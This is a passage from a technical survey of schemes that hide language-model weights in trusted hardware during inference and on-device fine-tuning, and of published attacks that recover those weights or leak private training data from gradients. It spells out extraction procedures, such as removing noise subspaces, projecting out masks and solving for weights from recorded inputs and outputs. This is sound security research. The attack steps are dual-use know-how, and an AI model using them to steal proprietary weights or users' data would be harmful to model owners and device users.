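| (60, 2, 110) | **0.99** | 0.02 | −0.54 |
| (3, 90, 150) | **0.70** | 0.51 | −0.56 |

All three released columns now look most like the first public column, so ArrowMatch gets two of them wrong. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ArrowCloak reduced the attack's success to within about 10 per cent of the level for a fully hidden model. But ArrowCloak was designed to stop ArrowMatch, which has no step for removing v.

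In *LoRO* (2025), Xiong, Sun and colleagues also broke earlier schemes with an attack that uses the public model, then proposed a low-rank mask that covers every weight. They reported that stolen copies reached only 0.94 times the black-box reference, and that inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE.

### Noise drawn from a short list

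The next attack, in February 2026, targeted the noise that hides the values passing between the TEE and the GPU. TransLinkGuard hides some of these values with one-time pads, as TEESlice does, so the TEE must calculate mW for each new random list m. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found that with fresh noise, Llama-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce the first token for a 128-token prompt.

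A tempting shortcut is to prepare a few random lists, n₁ to n_K, and store each one with its product nᵢW. For each request, the TEE combines them using new random coefficients:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W)

This cut the wait to 3.6 seconds. However, if K is 10, every m lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace, although the layer's input has 14,336 numbers. An attacker can learn that subspace and remove it:

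1. Send an input of all zeros to the TEE's masking step slightly more than K times. The outputs contain only shuffled noise, which reveals the subspace.
2. Build a filter that removes everything in that subspace.
3. Send an input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, filter the output, and see where the 1 has moved.
4. Repeat this for every position to recover the secret permutation, and use it to unlock the weights.

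The attack needed 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes for a layer of Llama-3 8B. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. A layer of a 405-billion-parameter model took about 101 minutes. The reconstructed Llama-3 8B scored 82.34 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. Using more stored lists only lengthened the attack in proportion, and combining a random subset of them each time only increased the number of queries needed.

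Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of TransLinkGuard, which used stored noise. They argue that such systems need stored noise to run large models at a useful speed. Their attacker also feeds chosen values to the TEE, whereas the attackers in the other papers follow the protocol and only observe. A check on the GPU's work might catch this interference, but an attacker can defeat the check if it also relies on stored values. SOTER and TSQP hide test inputs among the real ones and build every test from ten fixed lists. An attacker can compare two batches of traffic to find the subspace that contains the tests, then answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else.

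### Projecting out ArrowCloak's mask

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) used a similar idea against ArrowCloak. Its attack, ArrowRevelio, finds the direction of v and projects it out of (removes it from) both the public and the released columns.

In the example, v affects only the third number in each column, so projecting it out means ignoring that number.

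| Released column, without v | With (30, 0) | With (0, 30) | With (−30, −30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−62, −62) | −0.71 | −0.71 | **1.00** |
| (60, 2) | **1.00** | 0.03 | −0.73 |
| (3, 90) | 0.03 | **1.00** | −0.73 |

The correct matches are clear again. The attacker can now estimate how much the TEE scaled each column and how much of the mask it added. For the released column (60, 2, 110), the best fit is twice the public column plus (0, 0, 30):

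2 × (30, 0, 40) + (0, 0, 30) = (60, 0, 110)

Subtracting the mask from the released column and halving the result gives (30, 1, 40). This is exactly the private column, including the 1 that came from fine-tuning.

The example assumes that the attacker knows the direction of v, which would be hard to estimate from only three columns. A real matrix has hundreds of columns, each containing a different amount of v. ArrowRevelio estimates the direction of v by using singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the direction in which the columns vary most. This estimate was within 0.032 degrees of the true direction in all three models where Liu and colleagues checked it. The attack then chooses the best overall set of matches in which no public column appears twice.

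| Model and task | Columns matched | Victim's score | Copy's score | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, classifying photographs | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, judging sentiment | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, judging sentiment | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The polyp scores measure how well the model's outline overlaps with the true one. ArrowRevelio also matched 100 per cent of the columns in two image generators adapted with LoRA. One of these generators draws emoji, and its copy produced the same main subjects as the original with different accessories and backgrounds.

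The attack needs no labelled data or queries to the victim model, and it took 11.5 seconds on BERT. It depends on v standing out from the weights, so a weaker mask might be harder to find. But a weaker mask would also change the columns' directions less, which would help ArrowMatch. Liu and colleagues used the mask strengths in ArrowCloak's released code and did not look for a strength that would defeat both attacks.

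### Why the hardness claim fails

Wang and colleagues had also argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. An LWE problem is a set of equations of the form

b = a·s + e (mod q)

The attacker knows b and the random list a, and has to find the secret list s. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. Finding s would be ordinary algebra without the small random error e, but cryptographers believe the error makes the problem infeasible for suitable sizes.

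If H is ArrowCloak's secret transformation, the released matrix is W̃ = WH. Wang and colleagues rewrote this as

W_public = W̃H⁻¹ + (W_public − W)

They treated the public weights as b, the released weights as a, H⁻¹ as the secret and the change from fine-tuning as the error.

Liu and colleagues point out that this reduction is in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE is to solve, Wang and colleagues needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. They showed only that an ArrowCloak problem can be written in a form that resembles LWE, which is also true of many easy problems. For example, a sudoku with one empty square has the same form as a hard sudoku but is easy to solve.

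The comparison has other faults:

- **Rounding.** LWE uses whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiplied every matrix by a large factor and rounded it. This multiplies W_public by the factor once, but it multiplies the product W̃H⁻¹ by the factor twice, so the two sides no longer match.
- **Randomness.** In standard LWE, a is uniformly random and e is independent of it. In ArrowCloak, both depend on the private weights.

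To support the comparison, Wang and colleagues had checked that the fine-tuning changes were spread widely enough and looked normally distributed. When Liu and colleagues repeated the checks on six models, every layer passed the spread test, but only BERT passed the normality test in every layer. ArrowRevelio still matched all of BERT's columns, as well as 99.91 per cent of the columns in a version of ViT whose changes Liu and colleagues had drawn from a normal distribution.

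Chiang and colleagues had identified a flaw in the LWE argument a few weeks earlier, in *MOSAIC*, but did not test whether ArrowCloak could be broken in practice. The flaw alone doesn't show that the scheme is weak, but ArrowRevelio shows that it can be broken.

### Comparing refreshed masks

Several schemes change their masks from time to time so that an attacker can't gradually learn about any one mask. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that this can help the attacker. Their attack, Collapse, compares several masked versions of the same weights. It targets the standard form (W + S + L)DΠ, which covers the whole family of schemes, and assumes that the sparse mask S stays fixed while the other parts change.

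The attack has three stages:

1. **Line up the columns.** Suppose the masks have rank 1, and the attacker takes ten columns from each of two versions. If both groups come from the same ten original columns, the 20 columns contain only 12 independent directions, ten from the original columns and one from each mask. If one of the columns is different, there are 13. By swapping columns and counting again, the attacker can work out which columns correspond.
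2. **Remove the low-rank masks.** Two separate groups of columns from the same pair of versions have only the mask directions in common. The attacker finds these directions for two pairs of versions, four versions in all, and solves for the columns without their low-rank masks.
3. **Use the public model.** The attacker matches the columns by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and estimates their lengths. Entries that differ unusually from the public model probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with public values. Finally, the attacker trains the model on up to 1 per cent of the task data.

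Zhou and colleagues tested this on ten combinations of model and task.

| Scheme | Average accuracy of the copy | Ratio to black-box |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 90.54% | 1.45 |
| LoRO | 90.63% | 1.45 |
| TSQP | 90.53% | 1.45 |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.59% | 1.45 |
| ArrowCloak | 90.33% | 1.45 |
| Full standard form | 89.97% | 1.44 |
| No protection | 91.11% | 1.46 |
| Black-box reference | 62.51% | 1.00 |

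These figures come from single runs, but the gap between the copies and the black-box reference is far larger than the differences between schemes. Zhou and colleagues checked each stage separately in three further runs on BERT. Collapse lined up all the columns and recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97 per cent similarity, so its success isn't due to the final training.

LoRO's own tests had given a ratio of 0.94. Collapse raised it to 1.45, although the two papers used different sets of experiments.

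If the mask never changed, Collapse would have no versions to compare, but ArrowRevelio needs only one version. Changing the sparse mask as well might make the versions harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues outline how to extend Collapse to that case but report no results.

All these experiments used finished models. If a device kept training a LoRA adapter and merging it into the weights, each masked version would also contain a different low-rank change. An attacker could treat this change as part of the mask and might recover the base weights without the adapter. Neither *Game of Arrows* nor the later papers test this.

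### The case against cheap masks

These attacks suggest a general argument:

1. The TEE must be able to undo a mask cheaply.
2. A mask that is cheap to undo has a simple structure.
3. A simple structure leaves some property of the weights unchanged.
4. An attacker with the public starting model can use that property to recover the weights.

The first step follows from the purpose of offloading, which is to reduce the TEE's work. In *SLIM*, a 2026 proposal for another masking system, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma that secure schemes are slow and fast ones are insecure. A designer can move some of the extra computation to the GPU, as *Amulet* does, but this also slows inference.

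Masks that need little computation also use few secret numbers. For a 768 by 768 matrix, ArrowCloak hides 589,824 weights with about 3,000 secret numbers. A small secret can be enough, since ordinary encryption can protect a whole disk with a 256-bit key, but a GPU can't multiply by weights encrypted that way. A mask has to let the GPU do useful arithmetic, so designers use simple operations such as scaling and addition.

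The weakest step in the argument is the claim that simple structure always leaves something for an attacker to use. Scaling and permutation preserve directions, and a low-rank mask leaves most dimensions of each column unchanged. But these facts are about particular masks, and nobody has proved that every mask that takes little compute must fail. LWE has a simple linear structure, yet cryptographers believe its random error makes it hard to solve. A masking scheme with a valid reduction from LWE would be a counterexample to the claim, but ArrowCloak did not provide such a reduction.

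Designers can respond by accepting the overhead of a more complex mask, withholding the public starting model, or using operations that preserve less information about the weights. Researchers have tested all three to some extent.

### Raising the rank of the mask

ArrowCloak uses one mask direction, so an obvious fix is to use more. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, whose columns mostly have 768 numbers, using a sentiment task with two possible answers.

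| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Agreement with victim | TEE's correction work, as a share of running the protected layers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The last column is based on Liu and colleagues' count of arithmetic operations, not on timings. At rank 512, the copy agrees with the victim no more often than a coin toss would, but correcting the mask takes as much arithmetic as running the protected layers in the TEE, so there is no reason to use the GPU.

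The three-column example shows why agreement falls even though the matches remain correct. In that example, the attacker couldn't distinguish the mask from a private change to the third number. ArrowRevelio fills in the public model's value, so it loses any private change in the mask's direction. At rank 512, the mask covers two-thirds of the dimensions in a column of 768 numbers, and ArrowRevelio loses most of the private changes.

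A real attacker might do better than these figures suggest. ArrowRevelio uses no labelled data, whereas ArrowMatch and Collapse finish by training the copy on a small amount of it. At rank 256, for example, an attacker could start that training from a model that already agrees with the victim three times out of four. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much the training would raise the score. Until someone does, the table can't show what rank is enough to bring an attacker down to the black-box reference.

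A higher rank may be more effective against Collapse. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the attack's second stage needs six independent directions for each unit of rank, so with columns of 768 numbers it can work only up to rank 128. At that rank, the TEE's correction already takes a quarter as much computation as running the layers.

### Keeping the base model private

The last step of the argument fails if the attacker doesn't have the starting model. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving ArrowRevelio a different GPT-2, one with the same architecture as the starting model but which someone else had trained independently.

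| Starting model | Columns matched | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The one used for fine-tuning | 100% | 91.06% |
| An independently trained one | 0.09% | 51.83% |

With the wrong base, the copy did little better than guessing. Keeping the base private therefore defends against this attack, and it should also stop ArrowMatch and the last stage of Collapse, which rely on the same comparison.

An attacker without the public model could still remove the low-rank masks, because the first two stages of Collapse don't use it. The remaining columns would be in an unknown order and at unknown scales, and the attacker would need another way to recover both. Saini and colleagues' attack doesn't need a public model, because it recovers the secret permutations from the TEE's outputs.

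Few developers have a private base model. Wang and colleagues assume a public base because training a large model from scratch is so expensive. A vendor with a private base would have to keep it secret for as long as any model derived from it was in use. If the base leaked, attackers could use it against every masked model the vendor had fine-tuned from it.

Anyone who uses a public base model should assume that the attacker can identify it. Liu and colleagues' attack scores each candidate model by how clearly its columns match the released ones. The right version of GPT-2 scored 0.805 and the wrong one scored 0.009.

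### Mixing rows and columns

Zhou and colleagues' extended scheme tries to remove the property that all these attacks use. Because it blends pairs of columns and pairs of rows, no released column keeps its original direction. The scheme also keeps the earlier masks:

W̃ = M₁⁻¹(W + L + S)M₂

M₁ and M₂ are the secret mixing matrices. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

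Collapse's copies averaged only 62.23 per cent accuracy against this scheme, equal to the black-box reference, compared with 89.67 per cent against the best earlier scheme. But Zhou and colleagues used the version of Collapse they had built for the old masks, with the same settings. That version looks for individual columns that survive masking, and the new scheme was designed so that none do. The researchers claim no general security for the scheme and leave attacks on the mixing matrices to future work.

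If the scheme mixed only the columns, an attacker could adapt by comparing each released column with every possible pair of public columns. A matrix with 768 columns has 294,528 pairs, few enough for a computer to check. Mixing the rows as well prevents this direct comparison because it changes the numbers within each column.

Even so, the mixing leaves something unchanged. In the example that Zhou and colleagues give, the TEE mixes each pair of columns using a small matrix

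B = [1, α; β, 1 + αβ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its determinant is 1 × (1 + αβ) − αβ = 1, whatever the secret values of α and β. Suppose the TEE mixes pairs of rows with a matrix A of the same kind. If C is the 2 by 2 block of numbers where a pair of rows crosses a pair of columns, the released block is A⁻¹CB, and

det(A⁻¹CB) = det(C)

Without the masks L and S, each of these blocks would therefore have the same determinant as the corresponding block of private weights, and that determinant should be close to that of the matching block in the public model. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to remove L and S and work out which rows and columns the TEE had paired. But an adapted attack could build on this similarity, which Collapse as tested doesn't check for.

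## Fine-tuning a model whose weights stay hidden

Suppose a company ships a language model whose weights it wants to keep secret, and a phone's owner wants to train it on private messages. Sending the messages to the company would expose them, and giving the owner a readable model would expose the weights. The TEE and masking designs in the previous sections hide a model that only answers requests. Training needs more values from inside the model, and an attacker can sometimes use them to calculate the weights.

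The most direct solution is to train entirely inside a TEE. LoRA training of a 3-billion-parameter model might fit in a phone's protected memory, as estimated earlier, but none of the phone prototypes supports it. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a cloud service that runs a base model and a private adapter inside a server TEE. The client and the adapter's owner each check the attestation before releasing any secrets. The service only runs models, but private training on a phone would need the same two-way check. The other proposals leave part of the work outside the TEE.

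### How training can reveal W

In a LoRA layer, y = Wx + BAx, with W hidden in the TEE, the owner trains B and A on the GPU. The training software works with each token's input x and the gradient g at the layer's output. It usually receives Wx too, because it has to add BAx to it. If it receives only the sum y, the owner can still recover Wx by subtracting BAx, since they know B and A.

Each token therefore gives the owner one pair, x and Wx. Suppose W has n columns. The owner collects n inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the matching outputs as the columns of Z. Then

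Z = WX, so W = ZX⁻¹

This works if the inputs are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For example, suppose a hidden 2 by 2 matrix W turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and (1, −1) into (1, −3). Half the sum of the outputs is (2, 0), the first column of W, and half their difference is (1, 3), the second column.

A layer of width 768 needs 768 independent inputs, which two texts of 512 tokens could supply. A layer of width 2,048 needs at least four such texts. Every text passes through all the layers, so the owner collects pairs for all the adapted layers at once. Real systems round their numbers, so an attacker would record extra tokens and look for the best fit.

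LoRA makes W easier to recover than full fine-tuning would, because W never changes and input-output pairs from different training steps all describe the same matrix. The backward pass can add more information. The software computes Wᵀg to train the layers below, and a device owner who sees both g and Wᵀg also learns about the rows of W. For a 768 by 768 matrix, 384 independent forward pairs determine half of the unknowns, and adding 384 independent backward pairs raises this to three-quarters.

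The calculation fails in three situations:

- **The TEE hides one side of the layer.** If Wx never leaves the TEE, the attacker has inputs without outputs. But an adapter on the next layer needs that layer's input, which is often Wx after a simple non-linear step that an attacker may be able to reverse.
- **The attacker sees only masked inputs.** If x leaves the TEE as Mx, where M is a secret matrix, the calculation gives WM⁻¹. This is the masked matrix that the GPU already holds, so the attacker learns nothing new.
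- **The inputs are dependent.** If they cover only 300 independent directions, the attacker learns what W does in those directions and nothing about the rest. That may still be enough to copy the model's behaviour on similar text.

A designer could put the adapter inside the TEE too, since it needs little computation. The GPU would still have to run the masked layer backwards, which the masking schemes described earlier were not designed to do. Suppose the TEE scales and shuffles the columns of W and releases W̃ = WDΠ. If G holds one gradient per row, the backward pass is

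(GD⁻¹Π)W̃ᵀ = GWᵀ

The TEE must therefore send the GPU a scaled and shuffled copy of G. If the adapter trains outside the TEE, the attacker also sees G and can compare the two versions to find D and Π.

Training can also reveal the probabilities the model assigns to answers, even if the app never displays confidence scores. When the correct answer is a single token, the usual training error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. An owner who can choose the "correct" answer and read the error can therefore calculate p exactly for any such answer.

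### Copying a hidden adapter in one step

The most direct test of theft through training is in *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studied a provider that trains its own secret LoRA adapter for a public base model on another party's private data. Three existing protocols keep the data from the provider but show the data owner some results for each training batch. One reveals hidden representations (lists of numbers from inside the model), and the other two reveal only the model's raw scores for each answer. The attacker starts a new adapter of the same shape and trains it to reproduce these values.

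In a sentiment task, an attacker's copy built with the hidden representations from one batch of 32 examples agreed with the provider's finished adapter on 99.2 per cent of test inputs. An attacker using raw scores reached about 94 per cent agreement by adding public sentences to the training batches as extra queries, but gained little or nothing without those sentences.

The 94 per cent is less impressive because, on the three easier tasks, a model that the data owner trained alone already agreed with the adapter on up to 92.2 per cent of inputs. The attack made a bigger difference on RTE, a harder task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. There the copies agreed with the adapter on 82.9 to 93.0 per cent of inputs, compared with at most 72.4 per cent for the owner's model.

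Xie and colleagues prevent this by running the whole training step in secure multi-party computation. Two computers each hold a random-looking share of every private value. The shares add up to the real value, but neither computer can recover it alone. Accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of ordinary training. The two computers must exchange data throughout, a third party must supply random numbers in advance, and only the provider receives the finished adapter, so the method would not suit a phone that has to learn offline. It also assumes a public base model, so it hides the adapter but not W.

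### Training on a stand-in

Another approach is to withhold the full model. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) divides a model into a few trainable layers at each end, called the adapter, and a large frozen middle. The maker removes evenly spaced layers from the middle and trains the rest to imitate the full middle, which produces a smaller stand-in called an emulator. The user trains the outer layers with the emulator between them and returns them to the maker, who puts them back into the full model.

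Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success:

1. The full model with the returned layers must do better than it did before tuning.
2. It must also do better than the tuned emulator, or the user would have no reason to return anything.
3. It must do about as well as it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

The table shows the accuracy of GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on five of the eight question-answering tasks they report.

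| Task | Before tuning | Tuned emulator | Full model with returned layers | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 23.0% | 24.0% | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| HellaSwag | 40.0% | 35.8% | 41.6% | 40.7% |
| SciQ | 83.2% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| WebQuestions | 1.5% | 18.9% | 19.9% | 26.4% |
| RACE | 33.0% | 39.4% | 39.9% | 43.2% |

The method meets the first condition on every task, but it barely meets the second on SciQ, WebQuestions and RACE. Tuning helped the full model a lot on these tasks, yet the emulator that the user keeps scores within one point of it. On seven of the eight tasks, the emulator is within the five-point margin that Zhou and colleagues use to define theft, and the same is true for OPT-1.3B, the other model in the comparison. The emulator loses some general ability. Before tuning, it scored 33.5 per cent on HellaSwag, while the full GPT2-XL scored 40.0.

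Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleOT*, keep the same three conditions but choose the layers to remove more carefully. They repeatedly replace half of the layers with small networks called harmonisers, measure the error, and raise the importance scores of the layers that remained in the better combinations. The emulator keeps the important layers and uses harmonisers for the rest. They weaken it further by keeping only the largest components of each attention matrix in the remaining layers. They report almost no loss in performance compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

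Yao and colleagues measure the model's privacy by the difference in performance between the emulator and the full model. This shows what a cooperative user could do with the emulator, but a thief could also train it on a large collection of general text or on the full model's answers. The maker receives layers that the user trained on private data, and those layers may reveal some of that data. Because the maker holds the finished model, the user must either send every request to the maker or receive the model inside protected hardware.

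### Hiding the bottom layers

In 2020, DarkneTZ, the design by Mo and colleagues that hides the last layers, could already fine-tune a model on a device. The backward pass starts at the model's output, so it must pass through the hidden layers before it reaches the exposed ones.

In *Position*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead hide a few layers nearest the input and let the user train all the others. The backward pass can then stop before it reaches the hidden layers, so the TEE only has to run them forwards and never releases a gradient from them.

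They tested the idea on Llama2-70B. When the TEE hid the top two layers, an attacker could train replacements and reproduce nearly all of the model's abilities. When it hid the bottom two, copying the model was about as hard as if every layer had been hidden. Users could adapt both versions about equally well. The attacker had 51,000 examples but started the replacement layers from random numbers. Starting from a related public model makes this kind of attack much stronger, as Zhang and colleagues showed for image models.

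The paper also includes a theorem about why the bottom layers matter. In a simplified, infinitely deep model, replacing a low enough layer with randomly drawn weights almost always makes every token's output point in the same direction, so the copy is useless. The theorem holds for any continuous distribution of those weights, even one tightly centred on the real weights, so it can't show how close a copy must be to work in a model of ordinary depth.

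### Training through rotated weights

Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2025), in *ObfuscaTune*, keep the adapter outside the TEE but mask the inputs it sees. If each row of X is the input for one token, the TEE multiplies X by a secret matrix R and releases R⁻¹W in place of W:

(XR)(R⁻¹W) = XW

The GPU has access to XR and the true result XW. Solving for the weights from these gives only R⁻¹W, which the GPU already has, so the method avoids the simplest leak. The adapter learns to use XR instead of X.

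They trained LoRA adapters on four sizes of GPT-2 and closely matched the results of ordinary fine-tuning. On WebQuestions, for example, the largest model scored 32.6 per cent with protection and 32.4 per cent without. Only 5.2 per cent of its parameters stayed in the TEE. Using arbitrary random matrices for R magnified rounding errors and reduced the score to zero, so the researchers use only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it.

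The TEE does more work than its small share of the parameters suggests. According to the paper's formulas, it masks and unmasks the values around both halves of each block. If it multiplies by a full matrix each time, it does about a third as much arithmetic as the GPU does with the block's weights. The experiments used a second GPU in place of the TEE, so they would not have shown how slow this is on a phone.

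Frikha and colleagues argue that an attacker can't solve for the weights because there are five unknown matrices and only four equations. This is true if the attacker knows nothing else. But a rotation preserves the lengths of W's columns and the angles between them, so if the model came from a public one, an attacker could use a standard formula to find the rotation that best aligns the public weights with the masked ones. The method is meant for proprietary models, where the attacker has no public version to compare against, but most developers start from a public base.

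The attacker in *ObfuscaTune* is also weaker than a phone's owner, because it is a cloud company that follows the protocol and can't send the model its own requests. A phone's owner chooses the text, so if the model kept a public model's vocabulary table, the owner could calculate X for the first block, compare it with XR and solve for R. Frikha and colleagues say the blocks may share one R or use different ones. If they shared it, one such calculation would unmask them all. No one has published an experiment that tests either attack.

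### Learning from a locked teacher

*DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the secret model as a teacher, without changing it or passing gradients through it. The user trains a smaller student model on private data, using both the correct answers and the teacher's scores for every possible answer.

To let the GPU run the teacher, the maker shuffles the teacher's weights with one secret permutation π. The TEE looks up each token's embedding, reorders it with π, and sends it to the GPU. Each shuffled layer then outputs values in the right order for the next, so the TEE does only 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the arithmetic. With Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller Qwen model as teachers, the students improved on two tests of common sense. When the TEE didn't supply the right order, the teacher gave random scores and the students got worse.

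To test for theft, Mohanty and colleagues fine-tuned the shuffled weights on 1,000 examples per task. The copies averaged 0.98 times the black-box reference, compared with 1.69 times for an exposed model. But the reference model starts from random weights, and the victim models were all public. A sensible attacker would download the public weights or try to undo the shuffle, as ArrowMatch does.

The paper's formulas also suggest a simpler attack that needs no public model. The TEE always sends the GPU the same shuffled list for the same token. The owner can submit every token once, which takes about 250 texts of 512 tokens for a vocabulary of 128,000, and record the lists. Everything else the teacher needs is outside the TEE, so the owner would then have a working copy. The original table is outside too, with its rows in a secret order but the numbers within each row unshuffled. Matching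 a few recorded lists to these rows would reveal π and with it the exact weights. Mohanty and colleagues don't test this attack. Their system deletes the teacher after training, but the owner could copy it before then.

DistilLock can prevent unauthorised training, but it does not limit how much an authorised user learns from the teacher. Even if the lock worked perfectly, an authorised student would still need the teacher's scores, which are also the best material for copying the teacher.

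### Stopping a stolen model from learning new tasks

A thief may want a model as a starting point for new tasks, and may have plenty of data for them. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence designed for this case. It also uses one permutation, but applies it from the middle of the model, so a thief who couldn't undo it would have to rebuild half the layers. For Llama-3-8B, the TEE and the GPU exchange data 5 times per token under CoreGuard, compared with 155 under TransLinkGuard.

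In the test, the attacker had the full training set for each new task and fine-tuned the locked weights on it. On school mathematics problems, an unprotected Llama-3-8B scored 53.07 per cent, the locked version 6.22 per cent, and a model trained from random weights 4.05 per cent. Across four models and four tasks, the locked versions scored on average 1.17 times as high as models trained from random weights, and the unprotected versions 9.58 times as high.

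These results don't show whether the lock would withstand attempts to undo it. In the same test, TransLinkGuard scored 1.07, slightly better than CoreGuard, yet ArrowMatch and Collapse removed TransLinkGuard's protection almost completely. Those attacks need the public starting model, which a thief would not have for the proprietary models Li and colleagues have in mind. The thief could still start from a good public model instead of random weights, so the useful comparison is with the best public model after the same training.

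The paper also argues that finding π "reduces to" a Learning with Errors problem, but the reduction goes in the wrong direction, as ArrowCloak's did. An attacker might find π without solving any equations. The TEE receives a list y in its normal order, adds another layer's result to it, rescales the sum and releases it in shuffled order. Over many tokens, each number in the output may rise and fall with the matching number in y, which could reveal the shuffled order.

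*CoreGuard* covers only models that users run. If users could also train the model, they would be adapting it to new tasks, which the lock is supposed to stop thieves from doing. The defence would then have to keep the adapted model from working on any other device. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) instead changes released weights so that they resist further training on any data, which would obstruct the phone's owner as well as the thief.

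Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, protect the base model and its adapters together. They split each matrix into its largest components, L, and the remainder, W − L. The device stores only the remainder, and each official adapter carries L along with its own changes:

(W − L) + (L + BA) = W + BA

A stolen adapter would reveal L, so they also remove the largest components of the combined adapter and keep them as a key in protected hardware. An image generator produced the same pictures as before with the key, and meaningless ones without it. With the key, running time on a phone increased by less than 1 per cent.

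To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the damaged generator without the key. They scored its pictures with CLIP, which measures how well a picture fits its description. The original model scored 0.267 and the damaged one 0.118. One pass through 100,000 examples raised the damaged model's score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Removing 64 components per matrix instead of 4 limited the recovered score to 0.187 but increased running time by 28 per cent.

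The method also resisted Spectral DeTuning, an attack that recovers a base model from many fine-tuned versions of it. Ahn and colleagues designed the method to stop people without a key. If the key enters ordinary memory while the model runs, the phone's owner can read it and assemble W + BA. An owner who did this for several official adapters would have the kind of fine-tuned models that Spectral DeTuning needs.

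### What the published attacks tried

| Proposal | What the user trains | What the device's owner can read | Attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning | Outer layers around a stand-in | The stand-in and outer layers | Ordinary fine-tuning of the stand-in |
| Hidden bottom layers | The other layers | The other layers | Training random replacements for the hidden layers |
| ObfuscaTune | A LoRA adapter | Rotated weights, true layer outputs, the adapter | None |
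| DistilLock | A separate student | The shuffled teacher and its scores | Fine-tuning the shuffled weights |
| CoreGuard | Nothing | Weights, shuffled from the middle onwards | Fine-tuning the shuffled weights |
| LoREnc | Nothing | The damaged base and part of each adapter | Fine-tuning the damaged base; Spectral DeTuning |

None of these attackers used inputs and gradients recorded during training to solve for the hidden weights. Xie and colleagues' attacker used values from training, but to copy a small adapter on a public base model. So nobody has published a measurement of how well any of these methods protects a secret base model from a phone's owner who trains it on the device.

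### What continual training changes

The longer a model is fine-tuned on a phone, the more values the phone's owner can record. This hardly matters if the system releases x and Wx openly, because a few texts are enough to recover W. It matters more if the system adds random noise to the outputs. If the noise is fresh each time, an owner can repeat the same input 10,000 times and average the results, which reduces the noise to a hundredth of its original size. Limiting the number of training steps would help only if the TEE counted them.

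Changing the masks regularly can give an attacker more to compare, as Collapse showed. ObfuscaTune replaces its rotations about every hour, or after a set number of requests, to stop an observer from recognising common words. But R₁⁻¹W and R₂⁻¹W are rotated copies of the same matrix. An observer with both can usually work out how the two rotations are related and convert recordings made under the second to match those made under the first. The TEE must also convert the user's adapter whenever R changes, so the observer can compare the old and new adapters too.

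An adapter corrects the errors of one particular W, so it may not suit the next version of the base model. A company can train a new adapter from its own files, as Apple's outside developers had to, but a personal adapter may have been trained over years on messages that its owner has since deleted. The phone would have to keep the old training data, keep the old model, or start again.

LoREnc ties adapters to the base even more tightly. Suppose the new base is W₂ and the maker removes its largest components, L₂. An old adapter still carries L, so together they give

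(W₂ − L₂) + (L + BA) = W₂ + BA + (L − L₂)

Unless L and L₂ are almost the same, the last term disrupts the whole model. The maker could issue new versions of its official adapters, but for an adapter trained on the phone, the protected hardware itself would have to replace L with L₂. Ahn and colleagues don't test a change of base.

The owner's choice of training text may matter more than the length of training. Ordinary messages repeat the same words and subjects, so the inputs they produce may leave parts of W untouched. An attacker can write unusual texts to reach those parts and choose the answers the model should learn. The TEE can't simply reject unusual text, because real messages contain misspellings, several languages and lists of numbers.

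## What adapters and updates reveal about private data

The values produced by training a model on a phone may let the phone's owner work out the hidden base weights, and they can also expose the owner's private data. A server may receive the updates, malware on the phone may read the gradients, and anyone who obtains the finished adapter can test it for memorised data.

### How a gradient gives away its input

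Take a layer y = Wx + b, where x is the layer's input for one private record and b is a list of constants called biases. Let g be the gradient of the error with respect to y. Training calculates

gradient for W = gxᵀ

gradient for b = g

Each row of W's gradient is x multiplied by one of the numbers in g, and b's gradient lists those numbers. For example, if x = (3, 1, 2) and g = (0.5, −2), the phone sends

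gradient for W = [1.5, 0.5, 1; −6, −2, −4]

gradient for b = (0.5, −2)

The server can recover the private input, (3, 1, 2), by dividing the top row by 0.5 or the bottom row by −2.

LoRA adapters usually have no biases, so their gradients reveal x only up to an unknown scale, as noted earlier. For text, the direction of x is often enough to identify the token. A language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and a server that has the model can look for the token whose embedding points in the same direction as x.

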